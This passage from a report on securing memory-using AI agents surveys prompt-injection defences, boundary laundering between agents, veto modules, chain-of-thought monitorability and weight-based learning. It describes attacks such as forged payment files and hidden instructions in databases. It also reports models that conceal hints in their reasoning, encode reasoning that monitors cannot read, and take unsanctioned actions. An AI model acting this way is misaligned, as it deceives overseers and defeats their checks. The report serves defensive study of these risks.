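Even strong models may still need such defences. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite larger tests in which attackers adapted their methods and had some success against every leading model. In their own tests without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, while 36.1% succeeded against GPT-4.1, but these were prepared attacks from a benchmark. A company whose agent can move money should expect attackers to adapt.

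### Letting selected data influence an action

Later systems try to recover the lost tasks by being more selective. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the planning model keep planning as results arrive. When a result would lower the trust label of the planning model's context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. If the planning model needs information from the variable, a quarantined model can extract a narrow answer in a fixed format.

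With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the same strict enforcement, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's reasoning model o1. With the policy checks off, its additional machinery lowered task success by 6.3% and practical attacks succeeded again, so hiding data in variables doesn't replace the checks.

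Garby and colleagues let their agent, RANDORI, *endorse* data in its plan, which means stating that the program may trust a certain piece of outside data for a certain purpose. RANDORI writes each endorsement before seeing the data, so instructions hidden in the data can't add one. The agent also practises in a simulated environment and corrects its program there, which keeps real-world text out of the corrections. SPA, by contrast, makes one plan per request and abandons the request if the plan fails a check.

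The table compares the results. Without "data checks", the systems still separate planning from reading, but don't enforce their rules on where data may go.

| System and tests | Tasks completed without data checks | Tasks completed with data checks | Successful attacks with data checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on banking tasks, rerun by Garby and colleagues | 67–71% | 37.5% | None |
| SPA on AgentDojo, tested by Girrens and Wang | 53.0% | 29.0% | None |
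| SPA on tasks that span several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| RANDORI on banking tasks | Not tested | 65–75% | 2 of 1,296 |

RANDORI did about as well as CaMeL without policies, but the comparison used only 16 different tasks, so the uncertainty is large. When the researchers removed endorsements, success fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Endorsements also made the two successful attacks possible. In both, the user asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. For the invoice agent, endorsing whatever account the invoice lists would be just as dangerous. The company could instead endorse the amount and take the account number from its own records.

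*APPA* (2026) uses its policies to find another way forward when a check fails, whereas many systems stop the task. In tests on security scenarios and business workflows, it completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Those tasks differ from AgentDojo's, so the percentages don't show that APPA is better than RANDORI.

Tracking data correctly is also hard. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it under a secret condition, but not when the program leaves it unchanged. If a program changes a variable only when the bank balance is low, an unchanged variable reveals that the balance is high, yet CaMeL treats it as public. They built RANDORI on an interpreter with computer-checked proofs that rule out this kind of leak. Tracking also adds a delay, which *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*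 (2026) describes as substantial for agents that must respond quickly. The delay matters less for a job that runs overnight.

### Plans that involve helper agents and stored results

A plan that is safe within one agent can become unsafe when that agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address.

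The first agent fetched the data, and the lead agent had it summarised. Neither changed its plan, because their privileged models never saw the data. The lead agent then put the summary into its instructions to a third agent, which handled messages. That agent treated everything in its instructions as coming from its user, and planned an extra email to the attacker. The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes a trusted instruction at the boundary between two agents.

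Their remedy splits each request between agents into an instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and the data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output, and the helper's planning model never receives the data. On AgentDojo tasks divided among several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the two-part requests. On the industrial tasks, adding the two-part requests lowered the success rate by 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

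A helper can also have a much narrower output. In a design Willison describes, a separate helper reads each file and returns only whether it is relevant. An attacker who controls a file can make the helper answer wrongly about that file, but can't use it to send the lead agent instructions.

SPA applies the separation to stored results. When a later request needs something from memory, the planning model sees a description, such as "invoice details from Monday's request", but not the contents. The program retrieves the contents and their original trust label when it carries out the plan. If a bank account number came from an untrusted invoice on Monday, it is still untrusted on Tuesday and can't be used for a payment that requires trusted input. With the checks on, the agent retrieved the stored result in 89.9% of the cases where it needed one, so hiding the contents did little to stop it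 from finding the right memory.

All of these designs assume that the original request is trustworthy. This is reasonable when a person types it, but less so when a timer supplies it. If an agent reads a supplier's email and schedules a task called "pay the new account at nine", the planning model will receive that text when the timer fires as if it came from the user. A timer's text should therefore have the same trust label as whatever wrote it, as a stored memory does in SPA.

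### Taking tools away before the first risky read

For many background jobs, the company can avoid tracking data by removing the tools that could do harm. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves when this works by comparing an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The first agent is secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the reference agent wouldn't also reveal.

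Dongol shows that an agent meets this standard if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, it has permanently lost every tool that a hidden instruction could use. If an agent instead reads an email, looks up a secret and only then gives up its ability to send messages, an instruction hidden in the email could make it send the secret first. The computer-checked proof assumes that each hidden instruction triggers a single tool call. It also covers only data leaks, although an agent without a payment tool can't make a payment either.

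An agent that has to reply to the email would lose that ability. Dongol notes that a system that blocks everything also counts as secure, so developers have to measure separately whether the agent can still do its work. The company should start a nightly memory job without tools for sending email or making payments, since the job can merge notes without them and would lose almost nothing.

When an agent needs a risky tool afterwards, a person can approve its use, but the approval has to be specific. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the approval permits the next message whatever it contains. A hidden instruction can then make the agent use that approval to send her private data. If Alice approves the exact text, the agent can send only that text. The finance department's approvals should be just as exact, because the first process to make a payment could use up an approval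 for "one payment".

### Background modules that can only block actions

Some designs give a background process the power to stop an action but not to start one. This makes it much easier to say what the process can do. If P is the set of actions that the main agent proposes and V is the set that the module permits, the agent can carry out only actions in

P ∩ V

A module that can only veto actions can't cause any action that the main agent didn't propose, however badly the module works. For example, a faulty veto can only stop the agent from paying someone, whereas a faulty payment script can send money to a stranger. An investigator can also trace every action the agent took to a proposal in the main reasoning stream.

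GRACE, an architecture by Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, comes close to this arrangement. It places an existing agent between two other modules. A Moral Module uses explicit rules to decide which kinds of action are permissible. The agent, which they call the Decision-Making Module, chooses the most useful action of a permitted kind. A Guard then checks the choice:

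Φ = MoralModule(o)

a′ = DecisionModule(Φ, o)

a = Guard(a′, Φ)

Here o is what the system observes, Φ is the set of permitted kinds of action, a′ is the proposed action and a is the action the system takes. The Guard can reject a′ and ask for another choice. It can also propose an alternative, which gives it more than a veto. A company that wants the simple bound above would have to remove this ability.

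Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an AI therapist, although they don't endorse such a use yet. A patient writes that they are going to a park and will hurt themselves. The Moral Module's rule protecting private data, including the patient's location, prevents the AI from reporting the danger. A human adviser then explains that the AI should have reported it, and the module adds a rule about foreseeable harm, which takes priority over the privacy rule. The next time, the AI is allowed to call for help, and the Guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service. Two early implementations exist, but the researchers haven't yet measured how reliable the full system is or how much the rules reduce the agent's usefulness.

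A 2026 proposal on the forum LessWrong makes the veto permanent. Six reasoning agents discuss what to do, and a middle layer adjusts the weight of their suggestions. The lowest layer, fixed in firmware and untrained, can veto any suggestion. It stops everything at a person's command and blocks any action with more than a 65% chance of killing someone. For other cases, it adds up weighted harms, with physical harm counting 1.00 and financial harm 0.50. According to the proposal, a hidden instruction can mislead the reasoning agents but can't change how two numbers are compared.

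That is true of the comparison, but something has to estimate the chance of death first. If a language model produces the estimate, an attacker can try to manipulate the model into outputting 10%. The author has built only a toy version and acknowledges that the layer blocks only harms someone specified.

The author also accepts that the layer would preserve its own errors, and prefers a system that is "safely wrong" to one that somebody could change for the worse. For example, an action with a 60% chance of killing someone would pass the 65% threshold, and only the weighted harms could stop it. If the weights were wrong too, nobody could correct them without replacing the layer. Blocking an action can also be unsafe, as when GRACE's first privacy rule prevented a call for help.

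A module with a veto can also steer the agent's choices by refusing repeatedly. If the invoice agent can pay only one of three suppliers and proposes them in turn, a module that rejects the first two has chosen the third. Repeated verdicts can leak information too. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could leak a secret one bit at a time, because its program kept retrying after each policy check and each result revealed whether the check had passed. Ten such results can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. A limit of two or three refusals per task, after which a person takes over, would reduce both problems.

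The company can protect the veto from the agent without making it permanent. It can protect the module's rules in the same way as the goal store, so that named employees can still correct them, much as GRACE's adviser does. Those employees should regularly read a list of the actions that the module blocked, because a blocked legitimate payment may go unnoticed until the supplier complains, whereas a forged payment eventually shows up in the accounts.

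## What the written record of reasoning leaves out

Reviewers of an agent's proposals can judge only what the agent writes down. If its written reasoning omits what led to a payment, the reviewer approves or rejects a different argument from the one the agent acted on. Some researchers expected this problem to be small in agents built on language models, because such agents plan in ordinary sentences.

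### The case for agents that plan in text

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered in 2023 what would happen if the language model inside an agent developed goals of its own. Asked to organise a Valentine's Day party, it might write a plan that secretly served those goals. They thought this would be very difficult for three reasons:

- The model doesn't know that its answers drive an agent, so it has no reason to mislead anyone and can't tell which answers would steer the agent.
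- Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so they can't store a plan that it makes along the way.
- It would therefore have to write the plan into the agent's memory, where people could read it.

Much of their optimism depends on this readability. They start from Carlsmith's estimate of about a 10% risk of catastrophe from uncontrolled advanced AI and, in one illustrative calculation, lower it to 0.05%. Part of the reduction comes from cutting, from 40% to 4%, the chance that an AI's pursuit of power would grow until it permanently disempowered humanity. They make this cut because people, or even weaker AI systems, could detect such plans in text and stop them. Without it, the result would be 0.5%.

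Shane Legg of Google DeepMind argued in *System Two Safety* (2023) that a safe general AI needs a good model of the world, robust reasoning and a clear specification of the ethics it should follow. With all three, developers could build a loop in which the agent explicitly reasons about its possible actions and chooses the most ethical one, as a competent and ethical person would. Legg invited objections from the audience. One possible objection is that the loop makes an agent safe only if its deliberation determines what it does. If the agent settles on an action for other reasons and then writes a justification, the loop checks only the justification.

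Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* aimed to build AI from components that reason in human-like ways, to reduce the part of a system that nobody understands, which the company called "Magic". Conjecture wanted to keep track of where any Magic remained and, by default, to have nothing unaccounted for happen in the background. The company compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers have to label sections of code that lack the usual memory protections. Commenters objected that the proposal gave few details and might not compete with ordinary AI.

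Advocates of safety-first cognitive architectures give similar reasons for splitting an agent into components for planning, memory and evaluation. People can read and correct the text that passes between the components, and can limit what each one knows. But the text leaves out whatever a component doesn't pass on, and people still don't understand most of how a language model inside a component works.

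### Do the three reasons still hold in 2026?

#### The model doesn't know that it drives an agent

This is no longer true of the main model in most agents. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki describes reasoning models that operate computers, work with people and each other, and carry out research projects. In Anthropic's agents, Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows its next task. A model can hardly do such work without information about its role.

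This removes one reason for thinking that a model with hidden goals couldn't act on them, but it doesn't show that current models have such goals. Some background processes may still fit the original description. A summariser can work from a text and an instruction to shorten it, without information about which agent will read the result. A nightly memory job is harder to run without information about the agent, because which notes are useful depends on what the agent does.

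#### The weights don't change in use

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, find that deployed agents still normally keep what they learn in external stores and start each session with the same weights.

Fixed weights can still influence every session without any stored plan. If training left the invoice agent's model with a slight preference for paying quickly, that preference would affect every invoice, and an auditor would find nothing about it in the memory store. A preference is more limited than a plan, though. To split a forbidden payment over several weeks, the agent would have to record how much it had already paid, and that record would be in a readable store.

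#### A stored plan isn't secret

A plan in plain language stays secret only if nobody reads it or nobody recognises it, and both can happen. Claude Sonnet 3.7's notes on *Pokémon Red* were about as long as a 160,000-word novel, and *The Memory Trap* showed how hard it is to recognise a dangerous note on sight. A model may also be able to hide information in harmless-looking text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites work by Roger and Greenblatt in which models encoded reasoning in ways that human readers can't interpret.

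These difficulties are reasons to keep notes few and short, but the notes are still useful because a supervisor can search them, compare them with the transcripts and ask another model to check them.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also responded to an early experiment in which models justified a biased answer without mentioning the bias in the prompt. They argued that language agents wouldn't receive biased prompts, and reported that GPT-4 didn't make these errors when they tried to reproduce them. But an agent's prompt includes its memories, so a note such as "payments to this supplier are pre-approved" biases the prompt. Later experiments have found the same effect in newer models.

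### How often models mention what influenced them

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes a study of this. The usual test has three steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
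3. If it switches to the hinted answer, the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. According to Young, the rate in Anthropic's study was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more complete. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. This especially matters for a memory job trained with rewards, since its written reasons may not mention the shortcut it has learned.

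Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Hints that appealed to consistency had the lowest rate, at 35.5%, followed by those that appealed to the user's opinion, at 53.9%. An agent's memory contains both kinds of influence, since it records past decisions and users' preferences.

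Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If agents treat memories the same way, a supervisor would often see the agent mention a suspicious note but rarely see it mention one that seemed useful, such as the "pre-approved" note. However, the experiment covered one model solving puzzles, and only testing would show whether an invoice agent behaves the same way.

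The percentages also depend on how researchers count. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A hint can also appear in the written reasoning with no acknowledgment that it decided the answer. Comparisons between models in one study are therefore more reliable than any single figure.

#### The reasoning and the final answer

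Supervisors who read only an agent's final answers will miss much more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for references to the hint in both the reasoning and the answer, in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result:

| | The answer mentions the hint | The answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| The reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

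In more than half of the cases, only someone who read the reasoning would have found the hint. The company's nightly job should therefore keep the reasoning in its transcripts along with each session's result.

The company may not receive the full reasoning, though. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, as a safety measure. Google shows the full text in its console but sends programs only a cryptographic signature. Anthropic can return the raw text. If a company gets only a summary, its supervisors can see only what a background process has already selected.

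### Reasoning can be useful without being complete

A supervisor needs to know only enough about an agent to notice when something is wrong, not everything that influenced it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, calls this *monitorability*. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) states the practical consequence in its title. An agent's written reasoning might omit a hint about a history question but still include every step of a forbidden payment. It might also report the agent's reasons accurately in a form that no supervisor could follow.

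Whether information appears in an agent's written reasoning depends partly on whether the agent needs it to work out its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which monitorability was lower when a cue mainly affected the final answer than when an added condition shaped the steps before it. A company can use this by requiring the invoice agent to fill in a form before each payment with the amount, the applicable limit, the person who approved that specific invoice and the record of that approval. An agent relying on the "pre-approved" note would have no approver or record to enter, so ordinary software could reject the payment without judging the agent's explanation.

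In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called reading the written record of reasoning a promising safety method that misses some misbehaviour, and recommended using it alongside other methods. They also warned that monitorability might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring written reasoning would help in practice. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents took unsanctioned actions against the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said that its monitoring system would probably have caught these actions, but it wasn't running at the time.

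#### What changed in 2026

In March, OpenAI considered it reassuring that its models were bad at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning (*Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*). By November, it was less confident. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they control what they write. Better basic training and some changes in architecture improved reasoning without text, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the text. OpenAI called its measures of both abilities imperfect but concluded that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

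GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, had already moved in this direction. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's description of "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes. OpenAI reported the change but still released the model. Google DeepMind also found its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible and informative.

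Tests from outside the companies support this. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the tests, reports that Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only those that took about 6. Deciding whether to pay an invoice usually takes a person much less time. Mathematics and office work are different skills, but a model like Astra may well be able to make such a decision without writing anything.

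Developers may be able to slow this decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes rewarding models for monitorable reasoning in a later stage of training. The choice of reward matters because Davies and Bearman warn that punishing a model for what it writes may teach it to hide a bad intention instead of giving it up. A company that buys access to a model can't do this training itself, but it can run the hint test on its own agent, using notes from the agent's memory store as hints, and repeat the test whenever the developer updates the model.

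### Reasoning in vectors instead of words

A language model computes with *vectors*, which are long lists of numbers. To write the next token, it passes a vector through a fixed series of layers, turns the result into a probability for each possible token and picks one. It then reads this token along with the earlier text and starts again. A calculation that is too long for one pass has to continue through the text, which is why written reasoning contains so much useful information.

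Researchers have tried two main ways of letting a model continue without writing. One is to feed the final vector straight back into the model as its next input:

Ordinary model: vector → token → next vector

Latent reasoning: vector → next vector

The other is to run the same layers several times before the model writes a token. In such a *looped* model, 40 layers used eight times would give 320 steps of computation per token instead of 40.

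The first method appeals to developers because a token holds little information. A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536. No model would use all of that capacity, but a vector could, for example, represent several possible plans at once, whereas writing a sentence requires choosing one. But people can't read the vector, and the model may not need to translate it into words.

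Davies and Bearman say research models have shown that both methods are feasible. They know of no leading commercial model confirmed to reason entirely this way. Media reports described Astra as a looped model that still writes out some of its reasoning, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders access to a model's raw reasoning and details of its architecture. Otherwise, a company might keep reading text that the model no longer needs to reason.

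Researchers can also examine the vectors themselves, for instance by training a small program to detect signs of deception in them. *Beyond Training* describes such monitoring as still at the research stage.

If an agent reasoned in vectors instead of text, some limits on background processes would weaken much more than others. File permissions work the same way whatever the model is thinking, and so does a rule that nobody may pay a new bank account without approval. Sending each memory change through the main reasoning stream would lose most of its value, because the agent could accept a note and write down only "approved". An independent review that judges the agent's plan by the agent's own explanation would lose most of its value too. A reviewer would do better to ignore the explanation and compare the proposed note with the original records.

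### Learning that changes the weights

Text-based consolidation at least leaves a note that people can read, but researchers are now working on agents that store their experience in their weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented one such method on 27 October 2026.

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe the method in detail. Their model has blocks of weights that change at different speeds. The fast blocks take in recent information, and during "sleep" the model moves it to slower, more stable blocks:

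1. The system calculates the next update to a fast block but doesn't apply it yet.
2. It adds a small set of new weights to the slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as a teacher and generates text. The expanded model learns to imitate it, and only the new weights change.
4. The system applies the update and clears the temporary weights in the fast block for new information.

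The older weights in the slow block stay fixed during this transfer, so the new knowledge is less likely to overwrite what the model learned earlier.

In a second stage, called dreaming, the model writes practice texts related to a task, and the system trains a separate copy of the model on each text it selects. A text gets a reward of 1 if the copy trained on it does better on the task and 0 if it doesn't. No person supervises this stage.

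Behrouz and colleagues tested the transfer stage on models with about 3 and 8 billion weights, which are small by current standards. It classified texts more accurately than the comparison methods on three sets of texts where new categories kept appearing. More transfer stages also helped the model use long documents. These results support the method as a way to learn facts and categories, but they don't show how it would affect an agent's rules or permissions.

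The dreaming reward has the same weakness as the reward for a memory job. If the task measured how many invoices the agent pays on time, a practice text claiming that one supplier's invoices are always approved could receive a reward of 1. The agent would then learn to pay that supplier without asking, and an auditor would find no "pre-approved" note.

#### The argument for learning in weights

Xu and colleagues compare an agent's notes to a diary, which helps only when its owner looks up the right page. They argue that some knowledge should become part of the model, especially when an agent must combine things it learned separately.

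Suppose an agent has to combine any two of k rules. There are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Let ᾱ be the highest accuracy a model with fixed weights can reach on pairs that aren't in its memory, and let the target accuracy be 1 − δ. The number of stored examples it needs is at least

n ≥ (1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ) × k(k − 1)/2

With 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs. If the model gets half of the unfamiliar pairs right and the company wants 90% accuracy, the agent needs at least 3,960 stored examples. If the pairs follow a simple pattern, a model that learns in its weights may need far fewer, because it can learn the pattern instead of storing each pair.

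The result depends on ᾱ being below the target. A strong model may work out the pattern from a few examples in its context window, or the memory may state it as a rule. In either case, the formula gives no advantage to changing the weights. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this. They also haven't compared the two approaches on a leading model with equal computing power, and they say reliable learning in weights at that scale is still unsolved. They therefore recommend keeping ordinary notes and adding a separate, controlled way to train on selected experience.

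### Checking a change that nobody can read

Software can compare two versions of a model's weights exactly, but the result is a list of numbers. Even a small update with 16 directions of change in one layer of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 131,072 numbers, none of which means "this supplier is pre-approved". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that a single artificial neuron may store unrelated information, for example about both dogs and cars, and a fact may also be spread across many neurons. Xu and colleagues cite methods that can locate and edit particular facts in a model. These help an investigator who already knows which fact to look for, but a reviewer needs to find unexpected ones.

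| What the reviewer wants to know | A note in the memory store | A change in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Compare the old and new sentences | Compare how the two models behave |
| Where did it come from? | Follow the note's links to its sources | List the sessions used for training |
| Could it cause harm? | Read the note and test the agent | Test the agent |
| How can the company undo it? | Delete or correct the note | Switch off the new weights or restore an older model |

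Xu and colleagues want three safeguards for this kind of learning. The system should record the origin of every experience it trains on, save a copy of the model (a *checkpoint*) before each change, and run *regression tests* to check whether the update has made anything worse. If the tests find a problem, the update should not take effect. If a problem appears later, the company can restore the checkpoint. They call these safeguards requirements, not guarantees, and consider making them reliable an open research problem.

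The sleep framework calculates an update before applying it, which gives the company a convenient point to run such tests. It could test the expanded model on a separate computer while the old one continues to work. This would apply the proposal and commit process to weights, except that the reviewer would see test results instead of a proposed sentence.

The tests need to cover what the agent must not do as well as its ordinary work. If an update makes the invoice agent skip a required approval in one of every 200 relevant cases, a test of 100 such cases will miss the problem about 61% of the time. The company would need about 600 cases to lower that to 5%. Even then, it would find only the kinds of failure its cases represent.

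Rolling back is also more disruptive than deleting a note. If the company trains the model on a bad session in March and notices in June, restoring the March checkpoint removes three months of useful learning. The company could train the model again without that session, but it would have to keep the other sessions, pay for the computation and repeat the tests. Smaller updates are easier to undo. Xu and colleagues suggest keeping new learning in *adapters*, which are small sets of additional weights that the company can switch off separately. One adapter for each department would prevent a mistake in purchasing from affecting the agent that answers customers.

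The most useful safeguard may be to choose carefully what goes into the weights. Xu and colleagues would keep information that is temporary, soon outdated or specific to one user in an ordinary data store. Approvals are often all three, so the invoice agent could learn in its weights how to read an unusual invoice format, while the company keeps every approval in a record where people can read and withdraw it. Even with approvals removed from the training data, a model trained on 40 sessions that all end in payment could still learn to expect approval, so the program that makes the payments should look up each approval itself rather than rely on the model.

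## What the limits cost in capability and agency

A payment program that looks up every approval can pay only what somebody has approved, so the finance department has to keep up with the agent. People who review memory changes have to keep up too. The agent works without each change until someone accepts it, and some useful changes are never accepted because nobody gets to them. The review also takes computation and staff time. The limits may also reduce the agent's *agency*, its capacity to act on its own reasons, although on some philosophical views they protect it.

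### Waiting for a correction

Suppose the nightly job detects at 2 a.m. on a Saturday that a supplier has moved, and proposes a new address for returned goods. A reviewer sees the proposal at 9 a.m. on Monday, 55 hours later. By then, an agent that runs every half hour will have had 110 chances to use the old address. Such delays matter because an agent can do worse with outdated notes than with no memory, as the test with reversed facts showed.

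When a job proposes correcting an address, the company could sensibly let the proposal suspend the old note, so that the agent looks the address up or asks. But rules should stay in force until a person decides, because if a job could suspend the rule "ask before paying into a new bank account", one mistaken proposal would switch off that safeguard for the whole weekend.

Approving actions one at a time causes a similar delay. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because Claude kept asking for permission. In auto mode, a model reviews the actions instead. Business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more sets of code changes, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These customers may have differed from the others in more than their use of auto mode, so it may not account for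 the whole increase.

### Fifty hours of review a night

Imagine that the company now runs 100 agents, and that the nightly jobs propose 60 memory edits for each. At 30 seconds an edit, a person would need

100 × 60 × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours

to review one night's work. The company would have to employ more than six people to do nothing else.

Most of these edits concern things like date formats and contact names. If only 2% touch rules or permissions, a person can review those 120 in an hour. But a filter has to find them first, and one that misses 5% will let six through unreviewed every night, or about 2,190 a year. These could include the "pre-approved" note, since it looks like an ordinary fact about a supplier.

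A second model could review all 6,000 edits. If each edit and its evidence take up 2,000 tokens, one reviewer would read 12 million tokens a night, and three independent copies would read 36 million in total. Including the original transcripts would add far more tokens, but a reviewer can't see what each approval covered without them.

Real memory systems also make most of their changes without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found that ChatGPT had initiated 96% of the memory entries studied, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that 95.36% of 7,051 updates happened without a user command. Requiring users to approve each of these changes would overwhelm them with requests, about 20 for every memory they had asked for.

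Leaving the entries unchecked also has a drawback. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents stored when the user never responded to their proposals. Between 86 and 100% of the stored proposals appeared in memory as confirmed information. If the invoice agent suggested paying a supplier monthly and the head of finance changed the subject, its memory might well record monthly payment as agreed.

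### How carefully people review requests

The calculation above assumes that a person who spends 30 seconds on an edit will judge it correctly. Anthropic tested a similar assumption with 1,053 paid testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

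The model behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It allowed only six that a tester had refused, so a system that required approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Anthropic was making a case for its own product, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. Still, the gap between the model and the testers is very large, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from tired reviewers.

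People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of those the tasks required, taking about eight seconds per decision. More than a third of Yan's actions were out of bounds, which gave people a reason to stay alert. A nightly queue of memory edits is more like Anthropic's test, in which testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones.

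Setting rules in advance didn't help. Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

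Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This finding gives some support for showing people only the edits that affect rules.

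Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. The finance department may not have examined all 40 invoices it approved, which makes the nightly job's inference even weaker than it looked.

The next table combines these rates with the filter, assuming that ten of the 120 edits touching rules or permissions are bad and that the filter passes 95% of them on for review.

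| Reviewer | Share of bad edits refused | Bad edits stopped | Bad edits that take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in Yan's study who decided on every action | 59.6% | 5.7 | 4.3 |
| Anthropic's testers, on average | 13.6% | 1.3 | 8.7 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more requests | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| The model behind auto mode | 89% | 8.5 | 1.5 |

The filter accounts for only half a bad edit in each row, so improving it would achieve little while the reviewer misses most of the bad edits that reach it. However, these studies tested actions, not memory edits, and a false permission is harder to recognise than a destructive command. All four reviewers, including the model, could therefore catch a smaller share of bad edits in practice.

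#### Better requests

The wording of a request affects how well anyone can judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request gave the user too little information, for example by showing a routine-looking command that ran a whole script. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that the effect of security warnings depends strongly on their design. A request to store the "pre-approved" note should therefore say what the note would do: "If you accept this, the agent will pay the next large invoice from this supplier without asking anyone."

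Fewer, larger decisions may also help. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask users to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users approve 97% of single requests but reject 39% of plans. The 39% suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they notice, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. The nightly job could put all its proposed permission changes for one supplier on a single page.

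The company can also test its reviewers by adding a few false notes to the queue each week and counting how many they accept, as long as software removes the false notes before any agent reads them.

### Patterns that nobody approves

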